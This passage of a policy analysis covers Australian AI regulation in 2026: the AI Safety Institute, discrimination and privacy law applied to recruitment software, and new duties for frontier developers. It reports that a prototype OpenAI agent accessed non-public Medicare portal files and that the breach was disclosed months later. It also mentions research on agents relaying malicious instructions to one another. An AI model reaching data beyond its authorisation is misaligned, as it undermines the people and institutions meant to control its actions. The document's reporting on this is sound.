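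AI safety researchers welcomed the institute but had conditions. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI and had "credibility in Silicon Valley", because the institute would have to negotiate with companies for access. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the same university, wanted enough money for scarce specialists and computing power. He also wanted the institute to concentrate on risks that could cause severe or catastrophic harm and leave other AI problems to other parts of government.

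Participants at a roundtable held after the plan came out wanted the institute to have more than expertise, and discussed giving it resources, clear accountability and "enforcement capability", according to Minderoo's *AI Roundtable Outcome Report*.

Australians for AI Safety also cited a University of Queensland survey led by Noetel. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 90% said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks. The survey is good evidence that the idea was popular but weaker evidence that the institute will raise trust, since people often answer such questions generously and may have imagined a body with more power.

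### Staff and work since opening

Ayres had expected the institute to be running early in 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to be testing frontier models in-house by 30 April, but on 25 May its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established". The institute became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

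The institute's head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher who started in May. She had worked on AI risk policy for the Queensland government and kept her role leading responsible AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*. Her experience is mainly in governing how public bodies use AI, which differs from that of the frontier specialist Noetel had described. The institute has hired people with some of that expertise at other levels. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Charlton said the team included people who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and that Paul Salmon would lead its safety science research. He did not say how many staff the institute had.

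Conroy told the same forum that the institute would work on frontier risks and on immediate harms, especially those affecting marginalised people. This mission is broader than Saeri had wanted. It suits an institute that has to advise every regulator, but it spreads a small budget across more work.

Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month. He did not name the models or report any results, and it is unclear from his wording how much of the testing the institute did itself. Its partners include CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity and electronic intelligence. Australian researchers have also contributed to joint tests through the international network. These tests examined how well AI works in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud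 and cyberattacks.

Two research projects were further along. The AI Safety Institute and the Gradient Institute studied what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, such as one agent passing false information or malicious instructions through a network of others. Charlton described a framework still in development, but *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a ministerial release by Rowland, Wells and colleagues from the same month, called the project finalised. CSIRO leads the other project, on how people can oversee and check highly capable systems at scale. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

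The government has also signed agreements that could help with access. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), dated 1 April, provides for technical exchanges with the institute, but "is not intended to have legal effect". Much of it covers other subjects, such as data centres, energy and support for start-ups. Anthropic went further in its announcement, saying it would share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. The institute's website refers to memorandums with frontier laboratories in the plural.

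### Comparison with the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is far larger than Australia's, though Britain has only about two and a half times as many people. Australians for AI Safety put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reported that Britain had allocated the UK institute about A$460 million in the 2025 spending review, some fifteen times what Australia's institute will receive over four years.

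Australia's spending will be closer to that of other middle-sized countries, averaging about $7.5 million a year against roughly A$10 million in Canada and A$11 million in Singapore, on Weatherall's figures. Participants at the July forum strongly supported a much bigger budget. A small institute can still do useful work by specialising or joining other countries' tests, but it will struggle to test every important model itself.

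Like Australia's institute, the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so that does not explain why the UK institute has produced more. It has published comparisons of named models, including a finding that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

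In May 2026, Australia signed agreements with the UK and Canadian institutes. According to Charlton, the UK agreement covers sharing information and testing practices, joint research and support for the international network. This should save the Australian institute from developing every test from scratch. It will probably still need developers' agreement to examine models before release.

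## Whether existing laws are enough

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a retail chain buys software that scores CVs and passes only the top fifth to a manager. The developer trained it on the records of successful past employees, most of whom had worked without a break, so it marks applicants down for gaps in employment. It therefore rejects many women who have taken time off work to raise children. Nobody at the chain intended this, and the applicants receive only a standard rejection email.

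The 2024 proposal would have treated this as a high-risk use and required the developer to test the software and show compliance before anyone used it. The chain would have had to train someone to oversee the software, tell applicants that AI was involved, monitor the results and offer a way to complain. Both companies would have had to look for the problem, though testing might still have missed it.

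A chain that uses software to score job applicants may already be breaking the Sex Discrimination Act if the scoring disadvantages women. The Act covers practices that apply to everyone but disadvantage one sex. A rejected applicant can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle the dispute, and can then go to court. She has to prove that the scoring disadvantages women, and the chain then has to prove that its practice was reasonable. She needs figures on how the software treated other applicants, which the chain holds. A court can order the chain to produce them, but she first needs some reason to suspect the software.

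Since December 2022, the Sex Discrimination Act has required employers to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate sex discrimination at work, without waiting for a complaint. The Australian Human Rights Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. The duty arguably extends to biased recruitment software, but it doesn't specify any tests employers must run or records they must keep. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination contain no equivalent duty.

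The Fair Work Act makes discrimination in hiring easier to prove. If a woman alleges that an employer refused to hire her because of her sex, the court presumes that it did unless the employer proves otherwise. But courts look mainly at the actual reasons of whoever made the decision. If software sorted the applications, a manager who never saw hers can truthfully deny having considered her sex, and it is unclear how the presumption would work.

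A new privacy rule takes effect on 10 December 2026 (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). It applies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation's privacy policy must then describe the kinds of information and decisions involved. Rejecting a job applicant very probably counts, although the Act's examples concern government benefits, contracts and access to significant services.

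The chain does not have to contact her individually, explain her score or offer a human review. She can ask for the personal information it holds about her, but the chain may refuse if the answer would reveal evaluations from a commercially sensitive decision-making process. Most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

| | Duty before use | Who must discover the harm | Who must prove it |
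|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed guardrails | Test the software, keep records, inform applicants | Developer and employer | Developer and employer must show compliance |
| Sex Discrimination Act | Take reasonable measures against sex discrimination | Usually the applicant | Applicant proves disadvantage; employer proves reasonableness |
| Fair Work Act | None specific to software | The applicant | Employer must disprove the alleged reason |
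| Privacy Act from 10 December 2026 | Describe automated decisions in the privacy policy | The applicant, if she reads the policy | The rule gives her no claim for discrimination |

Existing law can therefore penalise those in the supply chain, but it leaves most of the investigation to the person with the least information. This gap does not by itself justify a standalone AI Act, because Parliament could amend discrimination law to require testing of recruitment software, which is the kind of amendment the Productivity Commission preferred. The National AI Plan proposed neither a standalone Act nor this amendment, though the government was considering reforms on algorithmic bias.

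Existing remedies can work when someone has a right to an independent review. In 2021–22 the Merit Protection Commissioner, who hears public servants' complaints about promotions, overturned eleven promotion decisions at Services Australia, which had used automated selection methods. People rejected for jobs at private companies have no comparable right.

### What the legal reviews found

Treasury's 2025 review of consumer law is the best evidence for the government's position. It found the law largely adequate for AI products and suggested only modest clarifications, such as whether a digital product is a good or a service, since the law attaches different guarantees to each.

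The review dealt with a narrower question than the guardrails did. Consumer law mainly protects buyers, and the buyer of the screening software is the retail chain, not the rejected applicant. If the software performs badly, the chain may have a claim against the developer. Even when a defective product injures someone, its manufacturer has a defence if the scientific or technical knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. That defence might help developers of opaque models.

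The medicines regulator also found its framework for medical software largely sound in 2025, though it sought clearer definitions of terms such as "manufacturer". Its conclusion is more persuasive because medical devices already face safety checks before sale. Those checks apply only to software that meets the definition of a medical device. A program that only transcribes a consultation does not meet it, but a similar program that suggests a diagnosis can. The health department's broader review of AI in health care therefore had to consider tools that the medicines regulator does not approve.

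Legal scholars have focused on areas without such approval. Natalie Sheard, who has interviewed Australian recruiters about hiring software, argued that the software can shut out groups who already face discrimination, and that the law is poorly adapted to it. ADM+S had made a broader version of this objection to the Productivity Commission.

A British parliamentary committee reached similar conclusions about the UK, which also relies heavily on existing regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and said that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers. These problems resemble those facing the retail chain and its applicant, but British law differs from Australian law, so the report cannot establish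 that Australian law has a gap.

On this evidence, existing law works best where a specialist regulator checks products before sale, and worst where an individual has to discover and challenge a hidden decision. The government's general claim that established laws are a sufficient foundation holds for medical devices and most consumer purchases, but is much weaker for recruitment and probably for other decisions about people who are not the software's customers.

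### Whether binding rules raise trust

In 2024 the industry department argued that rules would increase public trust and that trust would increase adoption. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including about 1,000 Australians. Only 36% of the Australians were willing to trust AI and 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, while 77% considered regulation necessary.

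The researchers also asked whether assurances would make people more willing to trust AI systems, and 83% of Australians said they would. But companies can provide some of these assurances voluntarily, such as following international standards and monitoring a system's accuracy. The effect of a binding law therefore cannot be separated from that of good practice in these answers. The University of Queensland survey has a similar limit, because its question was about an institute rather than legal duties.

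There is less evidence for the second step, that trust leads to adoption. Half of the Australians in the Melbourne survey used AI regularly, although far fewer trusted it. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* gives similar, more recent figures from the payroll company ADP: 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week, but only 13% expect it to improve their job responsibilities in the coming year. People may use a tool they distrust because it saves time or because their employer expects them to.

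These surveys support the claim that Australians would welcome binding rules. But none of them measured AI adoption before and after a law, so they cannot show whether the guardrails would have led more or fewer businesses to use AI.

### The Medicare portal

The breach of a Medicare statistics portal tested existing laws differently, because the developer's own agent caused it. The government dates the breach to 18 June 2026, a day earlier than some reports. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) says the agent was a prototype that OpenAI was still training. The agent reached public and non-public files, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

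The direct consequences were small. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent obtained no personal details, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was aggregated and had since become public. Albanese still called the incident "completely unacceptable" because a similar failure elsewhere could do more damage.

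It is unclear whether anyone broke Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The main federal offence for unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI's staff may not have known at the time what the agent was doing. Several Australian AI experts wanted the company prosecuted, but Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

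Existing reporting duties were also a poor fit. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report serious breaches of personal information that it holds, so the duty does not fall on an outside developer whose agent gains access to it. This breach also exposed no personal details.

In September the government asked its own agencies for a rapid review. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. One recommendation was to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Another was to examine changes to criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explained that this offence could apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company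 had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions, without having to show that it intended the conduct.

It is unclear whether the 2024 guardrails would have solved the problem. Their testing and disclosure duties might have exposed the agent's behaviour, but incident reports would have gone from deployers to developers. Developers would have had to show compliance before deployment, and OpenAI had not deployed this agent to the public. The breach is good evidence that existing law did not deal adequately with frontier AI, but weaker evidence that the government should have kept the guardrails as drafted.

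### From standards to safety duties

The government had decided on some binding rules before it learned of the breach. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI. He aimed to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027 and created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards.

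The July standards were mostly about infrastructure and copyright. Large new data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- pay the full cost of connecting to the grid;
- minimise water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

Albanese also promised that artists and journalists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training. His speech included no requirement to have AI models tested. He said it was "not our goal" to legislate for every possible risk, because that could drive away investment. The accompanying Prime Minister's release, *AI in Australia's interests*, described a single regulatory framework for large data centres and AI training.

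The government published a consultation paper in September, the same month OpenAI disclosed the breach. Pressure then grew for rules on the models themselves. On 12 October, a joint parliamentary committee on AI wrote to Albanese. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models before companies could train them in Australia. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the inquiry that the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

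The government added safety duties to the planned standards on 10 November. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties. Frontier companies would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, report incidents, allow independent evaluations, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator could impose penalties. The AI Safety Institute, which currently cannot compel a company to provide access, would carry out the evaluations.

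The government has not published the size of the penalties or an estimate of compliance costs, the same omission that weakened its case for the guardrails in 2024. It defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, but doesn't specify which models count or how the threshold will change. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to test models, a practical concern given the institute's small budget.

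### The 2024 and 2026 proposals compared

The November duties overlap with several guardrails, but they apply to a much smaller group of organisations.

| 2024 guardrail | Nearest duty announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish and maintain a safety and security framework |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and manage serious model risks |
| 3. Data and security | Security controls at every stage; no announced duty on data quality |
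| 4. Testing and monitoring | Allow independent evaluation |
| 5. Human oversight | None announced |
| 6. Informing people | None announced |
| 7. Ways to challenge outcomes | None announced |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | Published frameworks; no announced duty to inform deployers |
| 9. Records | None announced separately |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Independent evaluation, with no announced requirement to pass before release |

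The 2026 proposal is stronger than the 2024 one. Companies would have to quickly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Independent evaluation also appears to rule out the self-assessment that the 2024 proposal would have allowed, though the government has not explained when evaluations would take place or what would happen after a poor result.

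It mainly leaves out duties that would have helped people affected by automated decisions. The retail chain would not have to tell the applicant about the software, give her a way to challenge the result or keep records she could use. The company that built the software would also be exempt unless it developed frontier models.

### What would bind an ordinary deployer

None of the six duties would apply to a business just because it used AI in a high-risk way. The data centre standards would apply only if the business also ran a large data centre.

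On 21 July, GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reported a separate set of AI safety priorities, including the digital duty of care for online services. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report on the duty of care bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covers risk assessments and complaint processes. These resemble some of the guardrails, but the bill concerns online safety and would not govern a retailer's internal recruitment software.

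The priorities also include a framework for automated decisions within government agencies, according to Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities*. A person refused a public benefit might therefore gain protections that a person refused a private job would lack. For private businesses, assistant minister Andrew Leigh is examining how consumer law can address AI risks. Australasian Lawyer's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* includes privacy and workplace safety among the other priorities. This work could eventually produce new duties, but the government has not announced an equivalent of the guardrails for private businesses that deploy AI.

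The joint parliamentary committee's final report in November did not fill this gap. The committee heard that employees often feel managers impose AI on them, and it recommended that the government encourage earlier consultation. The government has not yet acted on this recommendation. Encouraging consultation would not create a duty to test software, and it would not help job applicants, who are not yet employees.

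Independent senator David Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. According to CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, he found the committee silent or too weak on key issues and accused the major parties of putting foreign AI companies first. The demands the article describes in detail concern data centres and copyright, not private employers' use of AI.

### Continuation or reversal

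The government can argue that targeted laws follow from its 2025 plan, which left room for further regulation. Ministers presented the July safety priorities as carrying out that plan. The Productivity Commission had also accepted AI-specific rules as a last resort, and the Medicare breach exposed a risk that no existing regulator could readily control.

The opposing view is that the government has changed direction. The law firm Baker McKenzie expressed this view in the title of its briefing on the July announcements, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Albanese gave it some support when he described the government's approach up to then as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" and promised to coordinate it. In November he warned about what had happened in countries "without guardrails or standards".

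The timing also suggests that the government did not simply wait for evidence and then follow its plan. It announced binding standards in July, before it knew about the breach, and added duties on frontier models only after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It now proposes independent tests and a dedicated regulator, neither of which was in the 2025 plan, so it has reversed its position on frontier developers. It is still following the 2025 plan for private deployers.
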